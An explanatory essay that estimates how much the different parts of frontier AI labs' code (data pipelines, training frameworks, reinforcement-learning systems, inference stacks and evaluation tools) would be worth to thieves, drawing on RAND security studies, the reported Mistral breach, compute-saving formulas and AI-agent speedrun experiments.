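# How much frontier AI labs' codebases are worth to a thief

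## The five kinds of lab code and who would steal them

Frontier AI labs, of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their customers pay for access to a finished model, which is a file of numbers. A large body of software cleans the training text, runs the training, tests the result and serves it to users. Security research first focused on the file, and RAND, an American research organisation, published a study on protecting it in 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended that work to the know-how used to produce the file.

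Model weights are the values that a model learns in training. Anyone with the file that contains them and enough chips can run the model at once. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, whether it is in code, in a document or in someone's head. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude weights, raw datasets and public knowledge from the term. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who stole that method before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have used the method to improve every model it trained afterwards.

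Code and insight only partly overlap. A lot of lab code is routine infrastructure that a good engineer could write again from scratch, and some insights are short enough to pass on in casual conversation.

### From web text to a paying user

Beam is a convenient example because the AI company Reflection described at length how it made the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anyone can download Beam's weights, but a model that customers can only rent goes through much the same stages of development.

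The first kind of code is the data pipeline, which turns raw material into training text. Beam's pipeline extracted text from 245 billion web pages, along with code repositories and PDFs, removed duplicates and poor writing, and sorted the rest by subject and quality. This produced 13.7 trillion unique tokens (the word fragments that models read), which Reflection increased to 23.8 trillion by repeating the better material.

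The pretraining framework takes those tokens and a model design and produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Most of the difficulty is in spreading one calculation over thousands of chips and keeping it running when some fail. Beam's run took just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia chips.

Reinforcement-learning (RL) infrastructure then trains the model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempt, and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The process takes a partly trained model and a stock of RL environments, the settings where it attempts tasks and is scored, and produces a model that can, say, repair software or search the web. Beam made over 100 million attempts in four weeks on 10,500 chips, running 110,000 at a time.

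After training, the inference stack runs the model to answer users' requests as quickly and cheaply as possible. For Beam, Reflection stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and uses a small second model to predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks. Labs need this kind of code well before they have customers, because reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate answers.

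Labs use evaluation tooling at several stages of the sequence. It runs a model on a set of tests and produces scores, which the lab uses to decide which data, settings and designs to keep. Reflection tested proposed pretraining changes on small models of increasing size, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (the weights used for any one token), before relying on them at Beam's 23 billion. It treated efficiency differences below 5% as noise.

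### Engine code, recipe and experiment records

Each of these codebases mixes three kinds of material that differ greatly in value. Engine code is general machinery that would work for any model or dataset. The recipe is the set of specific choices a lab feeds into the engine, such as data mixtures, learning rates, filter thresholds and reward rules. Experiment records are the logs, results and notes that show what the lab tried and what failed.

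Take the removal of near-copies from web text. It is a large step: in Beam's pipeline it cut the English and technical web text from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion. The usual engine is MinHash, a method from the 1990s. A MinHash program cuts each page into short overlapping runs of words or characters and boils the page down to a signature of a hundred or so numbers, so constructed that pages with many runs in common agree on many of the numbers. It then splits the signature into *r* groups of *b* numbers each, and pairs up any two pages that match on every number in at least one group. If *S* is the overlap between two pages (the runs they have in common, divided by all the runs that occur in either), the chance that the program pairs them is

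P = 1 − (1 − S^b)^r

The program doesn't determine how much similarity is too much. Someone has to choose a threshold, and values of *r* and *b* to go with it.

*MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public collection of mathematical text, uses a threshold of 0.75, with 11 groups of 10 numbers. By the formula, the program then catches about 1% of page pairs with an overlap of 0.5, 47% at 0.75 and 99% at 0.9. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which deals with multilingual text, uses the same program with different settings, 14 groups of 8 numbers and a threshold of 0.8.

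Zhou and colleagues chose the 0.75 threshold by running six settings over the same web pages and training a small model on what each one left, and they published the scores. At 0.70, 16 billion tokens survived, and the model averaged 17.3 on the core set of mathematics tests. The two settings at 0.80 left 29 and 30 billion tokens and scored 18.8 and 17.6. The best setting, at 0.75, left 26 billion and scored 19.4. This log is the experiment record, and it contains much more information than the number 0.75. Another grouping at the same threshold scored within half a point of the best, so the exact values of *r* and *b* may not matter much. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduced the score by about two points.

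A thief with only the recipe would not know where it stops working. *FineWeb2* (2025) reused the MinHash settings of an earlier dataset, FineWeb, for many languages, and the benefit of removing duplicates varied widely between them. A thief who also had the records could at least see what the original choice was based on.

The other codebases divide in the same way. The examples below draw on Beam, MegaMath and Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with their code, data and logs.

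| Codebase | Engine code | Recipe | Experiment records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Program that finds near-copies | Similarity threshold of 0.75 (MegaMath) | Scores from six trial settings |
| Pretraining framework | Code that spreads one run over 6,144 chips (Beam) | Peak learning rate of about 0.00076 | Trials on small models, from which Reflection worked out how the rate should change with size |
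| Reinforcement-learning infrastructure | System that keeps 110,000 attempts going at once (Beam) | Choice of tasks and reward rules | Logs of repeated runs at different learning rates (Olmo 3) |
| Inference stack | Serving program, such as the freely available vLLM | Number of requests to admit at once on each type of chip | Speed measurements behind those numbers |
| Evaluation tooling | Program that runs the tests and adds up scores (Olmo 3) | Which tests count, and how many questions each has | Noise measurements that led the Olmo team to enlarge some tests and drop others |

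Records are not always kept in a code repository. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that researchers also share findings in documents and chat channels and remember them, so a thief who copies every repository may still miss the most useful part.

### Three thieves

RAND sorts attackers into classes, from an amateur with a budget of $1,000 to a state operation with $1 billion, and pairs each class with a security level. The classes describe what a thief can break into, but the value of the stolen code to that thief depends more on what they already have.

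A rival lab has chips, data and experienced engineers, so it could put a stolen technique to use quickly. But it already has its own version of nearly everything, so it would gain only where it was behind.

A state-backed developer may have staff and money but be unable to get all the advanced chips it wants. Code that saves computation would help it make up for the shortage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of how far methods can make up for hardware, without suggesting that it stole any code. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training on roughly a tenth of the computation. DeepSeek put the cost of the final V3 run at $5.6 million, but that figure leaves out the earlier research and trial runs, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Another lab's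 experiment records could spare a thief such trial runs.

Criminals have no use for the code except to sell it or extort its owner. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP offered about five gigabytes of code from the French developer Mistral for no more than $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The group claimed that the code covered training, fine-tuning, benchmarking, model delivery and inference, and invited Mistral to buy it. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that the group had 450 repositories and threatened to publish them if nobody paid. Mistral confirmed a breach but denied that it had reached the core repositories. Similar code was on sale again in September, and Mistral denied a second breach, as Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*.

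At $2 per chip-hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues assume, $25,000 would rent the 1,024 chips used to train Olmo 3 for about twelve hours. Such a low price is hard to interpret. The code may have been peripheral, as Mistral maintains, the sellers may have been unable to judge its value, or serious developers may have been unwilling to risk buying it. Criminals who can't use an insight themselves can still matter as suppliers, because they can sell it to someone who can.

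One piece of Beam's data pipeline shows how much the three valuations can differ. Reflection built a classifier to rate the quality of web pages. In the company's tests, models trained on pages ranked by this classifier reached a given score on general web text with 26% less computation than models trained on pages ranked the same way by DCLM, a widely used free classifier. Suppose a thief had taken the classifier, with the code and labels used to build it, before the *Beam Model Technical Report* came out. Suppose also that the saving held for a whole training run, which is generous because English web pages made up only 35% of Beam's training text.

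The stolen files would have cut about a week from a four-week run for a rival lab that still relied on the free classifier, but a lab that already had one as good as Reflection's would have gained nothing. For a developer with 6,144 chips and no way to buy more, the files would have been like having another 2,100. A criminal could have sold them for whatever a buyer would pay. An outline of how Reflection built the classifier has been public since November 2026, so a stolen copy would now mainly save a thief the labour and trial runs of building another.

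Published code makes stolen code worth less to every kind of thief, and a great deal is already public. With Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released their training logs and repositories for data processing, deduplication, data recipes, pretraining, post-training and evaluation. They estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model cost $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 chips, not counting earlier research. Olmo 3 is far smaller than Beam, so its code has not had to run at that scale. Still, a thief with chips and competent staff can start from a complete working example without stealing anything.

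The question for each codebase is therefore which engine code, recipes or experiment records would add much to what a particular thief could download for free. The answer depends on the chips, staff and data the thief already has, and on the cost of making the stolen material work, which has to be subtracted from its value.

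## How security analyses weigh code against model weights

Analyses of AI theft usually start with *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It prioritized weights partly because they are so valuable and partly because they are easier to guard than most of a lab's other assets.

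The argument from value is that a finished model contains the results of everything the lab spent on chips, data and research. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights file avoids that spending and needs only the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into), which the thief might be able to work out from the file, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

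The practical argument for focusing on weights is that they are easier to guard. They take up terabytes, so a lab has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a copy, and few jobs require anyone to read the whole file. An architecture is much smaller, and many researchers and engineers need to know it, any of whom could memorize it and leave. RAND's 2024 study left out source code, though RAND considered the secrecy of code crucial to a lab's overall security. The study is therefore poor evidence that code is worth less than weights, since something harder to guard may be just as valuable.

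### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND calls its five attacker classes "operational capacities", and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept them when they turned to algorithmic insights in 2026.

| Class | Approximate size of the operation | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security experience, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
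| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or a single insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year, with state support | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 leading experts, for years, with state infrastructure | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

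A lab at weight security level 3 (WSL3) can probably stop an OC3 attacker from stealing its weights. Insight security level 3 (ISL3) means the same for its algorithmic insights. The other levels follow the same pattern, except that RAND calls such a defence only plausible at level 5. Neither scale measures how much the weights or insights are worth.

The insight levels build on the weight levels. A lab first protects its models and then adds measures for its know-how, because attackers can infer some of its techniques from the weights. A lab can still set different targets for the two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that aims for WSL4 and ISL2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights. Its models would be protected against an ordinary operation by a foreign intelligence agency, but its methods only against opportunistic hackers. Whether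 this gap is sensible depends on how much the methods are worth, which the lab has to judge for itself under the framework.

### RAND's study of algorithmic insights

The 2026 study rests mainly on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended and ten more joined remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and scanned the literature on AI progress and past thefts of intellectual property. They asked the experts which methods of theft were feasible for each class of attacker and which defences worked, then turned the yes-or-no answers into five-point scores. They compared the attack scores with the defence scores to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. The resulting catalogue has 44 attack methods in nine categories, with 38 of the methods taken from the 2024 study. Most of the six new ones, such as the risk from former employees,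 arise because people can see, remember and talk about an insight.

The panel was well suited to judging how a theft might happen, but less suited to judging what a stolen pretraining technique would be worth. The participant list has four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence, but only one person under AI research and one under AI safety. The workshop concentrated on what counts as an algorithmic insight, who could steal one and which defences would help, and did not cover what an insight would be worth.

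Brass-Gershovich and colleagues divide insights into three classes, which follow the order of a model's development:

- Pretraining and training-time insights include architectures, training algorithms, ways to fit a large run into memory, and methods of cleaning data. They would sit in the pretraining framework and the data pipeline.
- Post-training insights include reinforcement learning from human feedback, cheap methods of fine-tuning and ways of teaching a model to use tools. Many would sit in the reinforcement-learning infrastructure.
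- Inference and deployment insights make a model faster, cheaper or more capable when it runs, and would sit mostly in the inference stack.

Evaluation tooling has no class of its own. The closest example, training a verifier (a model that judges proposed solutions), appears under post-training.

The study notes that pretraining insights have historically brought large and lasting gains. It adds that post-training and inference insights may deserve particular attention because they take few resources to apply, so a small team could use them to strengthen a model that anyone can download. This suggests that the codebases' relative value depends on the thief. A developer with thousands of chips would want the pretraining work, which a small group could not use. The study illustrates the classes of insight with techniques from published papers, which show what an insight looks like but give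 little evidence of what labs still keep secret.

### Six properties, two of them about worth

RAND distinguishes insights by six properties. Four affect how easily an insight leaks: its size and complexity, how many people need access to it, the medium it is in (code, a document, someone's memory), and whether outsiders can detect it by observing the finished model. The other two, transferability and shelf life, affect its worth. Transferability is how well the insight works on other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or someone else finds it.

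MegaMath used a similarity threshold of 0.75 to remove near-copies. Anyone can memorise that number, and nobody could work it out from the finished model. It may not transfer well, however, because the benefit of removing near-copies varied so much between languages in FineWeb2. The code that spread Beam's training over 6,144 chips is far too long to memorise, which makes it harder to take, and its fit to a particular cluster may also make it harder to reuse.

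The properties are useful for assessing a codebase, but RAND gives no way to trade one off against another. It is not obvious whether a thief should prefer a technique that works everywhere for two months or one that works on a single type of chip for two years. Size is not a guide to value either. The attention mechanism behind almost every current language model is simple enough to explain in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend.

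Security analyses clearly distinguish insights from weights, which give a thief one working model at once. An insight adds value to each later model the thief builds with it, so RAND considers some insights more valuable than any single model. Building those models takes compute, data and good engineers, though a thief who lacks these might still use the insight to fill one particular gap.

The reasoning seems right, but it depends heavily on how long a rival would have taken to find the stolen insight itself. If the rival would have found it before its next training run, stealing it would not improve the rival's later models.

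### Where RAND stops

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to estimate the damage from the theft of any particular insight. They also decline to match defences to types of insight, because one insight can take several forms. A training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who developed it, and a defence chosen for one of these forms leaves the others exposed.

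That is a good reason not to assign one defence to each type of insight, but it doesn't justify leaving out value, because the recipe would save a thief roughly the same amount of computation whether it came from a repository or a former employee. On value, the researchers say only that their approach is qualitative and that labs will decide for themselves what is sensitive.

The reason applies most to recipes, which are often short and so exist in all three forms. It applies least to engine code. RAND mentions training pipelines that take tens of thousands of lines to implement, and an engineer who remembered the design of one would still have to write and debug it again. Experiment records are in between, since people remember what a set of trials showed but not every score. A lab that locked down its repositories would therefore protect most of its engine code, some of its records and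 not much of its recipe.

The study comes closest to giving a price in a story about an invented company, FrontierOrg, whose training recipe is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computation. No calculation supports the figure. In the same part of the study, the researchers advise labs to compartmentalize their know-how, with tighter compartments for techniques that transfer easily or stay useful for a long time. A lab following this advice would have to do some of its own ranking of techniques.

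### Aschenbrenner's case for secrets over weights

Two years before RAND's study of insights, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that securing algorithmic secrets was "arguably even more important right now" than securing weights. He said stealing GPT-4 would not help China much without the methods behind it. He expected weights to become decisive later, once a model could do AI research by itself, because a thief could then use the stolen copy to build its successors.

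Aschenbrenner estimated that the secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute to China. The estimate extrapolates a trend in which better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a similar rate, a halving every eight months or so between 2012 and 2023. If a thief is *L* years behind in algorithms and a theft closes the whole gap, the gain in effective compute is

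M = 10^(0.5 × L)

A lead of two years gives a factor of 10, and four years gives 100. One year gives about 3, which is also Aschenbrenner's rough figure for how much American export controls on chips raise the cost of compute for Chinese labs. The result depends almost entirely on the length of the lead. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead. If the gap were six months, the factor would be about 1.8, which is worth having but hardly a reason to rank secrets above a finished model. The formula also assumes that the thief obtains and can use everything the lab discovered in that period, though one stolen repository would contain only part of it.

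Another part of the argument does not rely on the trend. Aschenbrenner thought that labs would run short of fresh text to train on, and that more chips would not help a developer who lacked the methods to get past this limit. The candidate methods were reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material that models generate). If he was right, reinforcement-learning infrastructure and data pipelines should be worth more to a thief than pretraining frameworks. But he was making a prediction about methods that labs were still developing, and the reports on Olmo 3 and Beam have since made a good deal of such work public.

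### Ten kilobytes a month

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, rates the security of weights and secrets on separate scales. The scale for secrets is based on the most useful 10 kilobytes, in code or plain language, of what a lab learned in the past month. The lab is secure against a class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of losing no more than one kilobyte of this.

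Ten kilobytes is about 1,700 words of English or a few hundred lines of code. The code that TeamPCP claimed to have taken from Mistral was about 500,000 times larger. Dean contrasts the one kilobyte with two terabytes for a frontier model's weights and concludes that secrets are much harder to protect. The forecast describes the difference as roughly a millionfold, but two terabytes is two billion times one kilobyte. Dean also estimates that about a thousand employees at a leading lab had fairly broad access to the secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

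If Dean is right about how concentrated the value is, ranking whole codebases is crude, because a repository of millions of lines may be worth stealing for a few pages of it. But the 10 kilobytes are part of a definition, and Dean did not examine any lab's files to see where the value lay. The one-month window also leaves out engine code that a lab has built up over years. Dean's evidence consists of personal estimates and anonymous polls at security workshops. The polls covered questions such as whether a state would steal a leading American model and how much government help the strongest security would require. They help estimate the risk of theft but not the value of what a thief would get.

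### The SL5 standard

By 2026, the most demanding security work again emphasized weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft requirements for a lab that wants to withstand OC5 attackers. It counts AI research and software that could help an adversary build comparable models among a lab's critical assets, but it reserves the strictest isolation for systems that handle the weights. Its rules for buildings depend partly on whether the lab is worried about the theft of algorithms.

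They apply the same priority to staff. Each job is assigned one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access up to custodians of the weights, based on its access to the protected models and to security-critical infrastructure. An engineer who knew a whole data recipe but had no access to a protected model could be ranked below someone who handled the weights but knew little about how they were produced.

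Thiergart and colleagues are largely describing a different situation from Aschenbrenner's, so they disagree with him less than they appear to. They write mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research, which is when Aschenbrenner also expected weights to matter most. A stolen model that can do research could rediscover many of the lab's techniques for the thief. The standard takes its levels from the 2024 study, so it is not independent support for RAND's original priority. It draws on extensive consultation with security staff at the labs but, like RAND's work, contains no estimate of what any piece of code is worth.

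In an earlier talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said that algorithmic secrets are harder to secure than weights because they can be as short as a couple of lines of code. Thiergart added that stolen secrets can help an attacker plan sabotage better. A state that wanted to slow a lab down rather than copy it might value the codebases quite differently than a rival would. Engine code with a good public equivalent could still be worth stealing if it showed how the lab's own systems worked.

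### No published ranking of codebases

Nobody appears to have published a ranking of lab codebases by their worth to a thief. The closest thing is a comment on the forum Hacker News by luiscosio, who helped write the framework behind the SL5 sensitivity levels. The comment describes the framework as a way to label a lab's assets as well as its staff, and lists weights, training data, evaluation sets, agent tooling and deployment settings as example assets, without ranking them.

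The gap is not very surprising, because the people who could best fill it work at the labs, and a reliable list of a lab's most valuable code would also help anyone planning to steal it.

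## How to measure what stolen code is worth

Ranking the codebases requires a common measure, and the natural one is how much better off the thief is than if it had used what anyone can download. The marginal value of stolen code is the benefit of using it, minus the benefit of using the public equivalent (the best openly available code, paper or dataset that does the same job), minus the cost of making the stolen version work:

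V = B(stolen) − B(public) − A

The thief's chips, data and staff limit both benefits, as does how quickly the code becomes outdated. The stolen code's value can even be negative. For example, if a thief takes a lab's program for removing near-duplicates from web text and finds that it works no better than the free MinHash code, the theft has only wasted some engineers' time.

The cost of writing the code is a poor substitute for this measure. A lab may have spent years on a training framework that a free one has since matched, while a filter threshold that took a week to find may save millions of dollars.

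The owner's loss can also be very different from the thief's gain. If criminals publish a stolen recipe, the lab loses its lead over every competitor, and the criminals may earn nothing. If a state uses stolen inference code to run models inside its own agencies, the state gains something, but the lab may not lose any customers.

Code can also be valuable to a thief because it helps them steal something else, such as the model weights, or find a weakness to attack later. It makes sense to count this indirect value separately, because it has little to do with how good the code is and a lab can often remove it by fixing the weakness or changing its passwords.

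### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. Suppose a developer is about to spend $200 million on a training run using the best public methods, and then steals a recipe with a compute multiplier of 1.5. With this recipe, the developer needs only two-thirds of the computation to reach the same performance. For a run that costs *C* and a multiplier of *m*, the saving is

S = C × (1 − 1/m)

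A stolen file that cuts the cost of a run by a third would save a developer about $67 million on a $200 million run and about $670,000 on a $2 million run.

The multiplier can also be converted into time. If public methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, they catch up with the stolen recipe after

T = ln m / ln g

years. For a multiplier of 1.5 and the roughly threefold yearly gain that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, that is 0.37 years, or about 4.4 months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a faster rate of about four times a year in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. At that rate the lead would last only 3.5 months.

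The thief loses part of this lead while getting the recipe to work. If that takes two months, public methods improve by a factor of 1.2 in the meantime, which reduces the remaining multiplier to about 1.25 and the saving to $40 million. After spending $5 million on engineers and computing time, the thief gains about $35 million from the recipe. This assumes that the public improvements replace the stolen technique. If the thief can combine them with it, the saving lasts until someone publishes the same technique.

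Now suppose the thief steals engine code instead, and that 20 engineers earning $500,000 a year could rebuild it in nine months. The theft saves at most $7.5 million, or $2.5 million if adapting the code costs $5 million. It saves less if a free framework already does part of the job. This calculation counts only wages, not the nine months a developer would lose if it could train nothing until the code was ready. That delay could easily matter more than the wages, but free frameworks allow a developer to train in the meantime.

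Even a skilled thief would have to work to adapt stolen code. The newsletter ChinaTalk asked Amodei how much unwritten know-how a Chinese company would need to make the most of stolen weights. He answered that running the model was not that difficult, but using it to develop the next one was "substantially more difficult", because its makers had optimized it for a different cluster. Stolen training code should have the same problem.

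### A few lines of code

In this example the recipe is worth 14 times as much as the engine code, although the recipe might fit on a page. Amodei said something similar about labs' algorithmic secrets at the Council on Foreign Relations: "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking for government help against industrial espionage, so he had a reason to stress the danger, and he gave no example.

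The $100 million figure is plausible, however. To save that much, a secret would need a multiplier of 2 on a $200 million run, but only 1.11 on a $1 billion run. Amodei said in the same conversation that the industry was approaching $10 billion runs. At that scale, a 1% saving would be enough, though Reflection would have dismissed a gain that small as noise when it tested changes for Beam. As runs become more expensive, a growing number of minor techniques will be worth $100 million, at least to a thief who can afford runs of that size.

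In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured what some well-known techniques are worth in saved computation. They started with a small Transformer (the design behind almost all current language models), changed one component at a time, and recorded how much computation it took to reach a fixed level of performance. The components included the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the weights, and the schedule for the learning rate. Most changes altered the computation needed by a factor of less than 1.5, and a handful by a factor close to or above 2. The common learning-rate schedules needed nearly the same amount of computation.

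The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual factors, including the one for replacing the older LSTM design with a Transformer, gives a combined gain of 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. With a similar overlap, two stolen techniques worth 1.5 each would together give a thief a gain of about 1.7 instead of 2.25.

These small factors cannot explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier research estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. They found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated a 352-fold advantage for a run of about 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, which is in line with the 2023 trend for notable models.

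The other large gain, a further factor of 3.7 at that scale, came from the Chinchilla rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. Together the two innovations account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the shares add up. Everything else they included contributed a combined factor of 2.6.

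This largely supports Amodei's remark. Most of the gains came from two ideas, and anyone who understands the field could explain either one in a few sentences. But Google published the Transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022, so a thief could have waited and got both for free. The study can't show how many ideas with comparable gains labs are still keeping secret. If most unpublished techniques resemble the smaller ones in the study, a typical stolen technique would provide a gain of less than 1.5x.

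The estimate also extrapolates a long way, from Transformers with at most 29 million parameters in these experiments to Beam's 23 billion active ones, so a slight error in the measured growth of the LSTM's disadvantage would change the total a good deal. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data selection or reinforcement learning, and their study ends with innovations from 2023. Labs' most valuable secrets could well be in these areas.

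A stolen technique would save a small developer less than a large one because the small developer has a smaller bill to reduce. If the finding about scale holds, the technique may also reduce that bill by a smaller fraction. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain over the whole period, even after adding other researchers' estimates for data and other improvements they hadn't tested. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a thief without enough compute would gain nothing from a better algorithm until it got more chips.

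Techniques that help only at large scale are also hard to recognize in small trials, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, so experiment records from large runs are more valuable. A developer who can afford one such run, but not several to compare, has no cheap way to learn what those records would show.

The study also shows that a multiplier depends on what it is measured against. A series of ever-larger Transformers of a newer type gains about 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. A lab may be right that its recipe is ten times as efficient as the one it used three years ago, but a thief would gain much less than that if public recipes have improved almost as much.

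### Knowing the idea without the code

A thief would have little reason to take code if a good description of the idea behind it were enough. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with AI agents. It used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model, GPT-2, to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, the contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three.

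For each of 19 records in the contest, Zhao and colleagues gave an agent the training script of the previous record and asked it to match the next one. Some agents received no hints. Others received pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), a description in ordinary language, a summary in the style of a short paper, or a combination of these. The score was the fraction of the speedup that the agent recovered:

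F = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

Here *t_old* and *t_new* are the training times of the two records, and *t_agent* is the time the agent achieved.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model overall, recovered about 40% with pseudocode and up to 46% with all three kinds of hint. It recovered only 16% to 26% with the ordinary description alone, depending on how the agent searched for solutions, and 12% to 25% with the paper-style summary. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, because its attempts at complicated changes produced code that didn't run properly.

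In a further test, o3-mini had all the hints but had to build on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. With the same hints, it had recovered about 60% of the second speedup when it started from the real record's code, so most of the difference came from having a working codebase.

These models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect ran a speedrun with newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave them no internet access. None of the models invented a fundamentally new method. They differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. A thief with a lab's experiment records could skip some of those decisions.

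In a harder test, the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a new technique for the later stages of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a method from a recent paper, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training down, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

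The results from models that did know the idea are more relevant to theft. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out during the study, and both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text, but that model failed to match the published result too.

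For a thief who relies on AI agents, working code therefore seems to be worth considerably more than a description. The evidence for this is much weaker when the thief has experienced researchers. People set all the speedrun records and developed SDPO, so an expert team would probably need far less help than these agents did.

Even experts can be misled if they know an idea but not the right settings for it. Researchers long thought that a simple optimizer called SGD was inherently worse for Transformers than Adam, the usual choice. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found only a small difference once the settings were right, although they themselves found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with SGD and large batches of data. Someone who heard that a lab had switched to SGD might try it, get poor results and wrongly conclude that the rumour was false, a mistake that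 having the lab's recipe would prevent.

### Coding agents push the value in both directions

Developers now write most of their code with AI. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier labs code entirely through AI systems. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, from debugging training systems to running experiments, and the model has post-trained a smaller model from a fairly vague prompt.

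AI coding agents make stolen code easier to adapt. They can explain an unfamiliar repository and move it to other chips or into another programming language, as outsiders did with the leaked source of Anthropic's Claude Code. But they also make it cheaper to write equivalent code without stealing anything.

For engine code, the second effect is likely larger. In the example, rebuilding cost $7.5 million and adapting cost $5 million, so the theft was worth $2.5 million. If agents halve both costs, the theft is worth $1.25 million. The value would rise only if agents were much better at adapting code than at writing it. That is possible for a very large and well-tested codebase, where a rewrite would bring back bugs the lab had already fixed.

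Agents affect the recipe's value differently, because that value comes from saved computation, and agents do not make chips cheaper. If they cut the time and cost of adapting the recipe from two months and $5 million to one month and $2.5 million, its value rises from about $35 million to $51 million. But agents may also speed up public research. If public methods improved by a factor of nine a year instead of three, the 4.4-month lead would shrink to 2.2 months, and the recipe would be worth about $37 million with the faster adaptation.

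Epoch AI's results suggest that in autumn 2026 agents were further along in engineering than in discovering new methods, which would make stolen engine code worth less and stolen recipes worth somewhat more. This could change quickly, since Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. Experiment records should keep their value longest, because an agent can write the code for a trial in minutes, but running it still means paying for chips.

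### How far behind the public is

The gap between the best models that customers can only rent and the best that anyone can download gives some indication of how much labs still know that others don't. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached a downloadable model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

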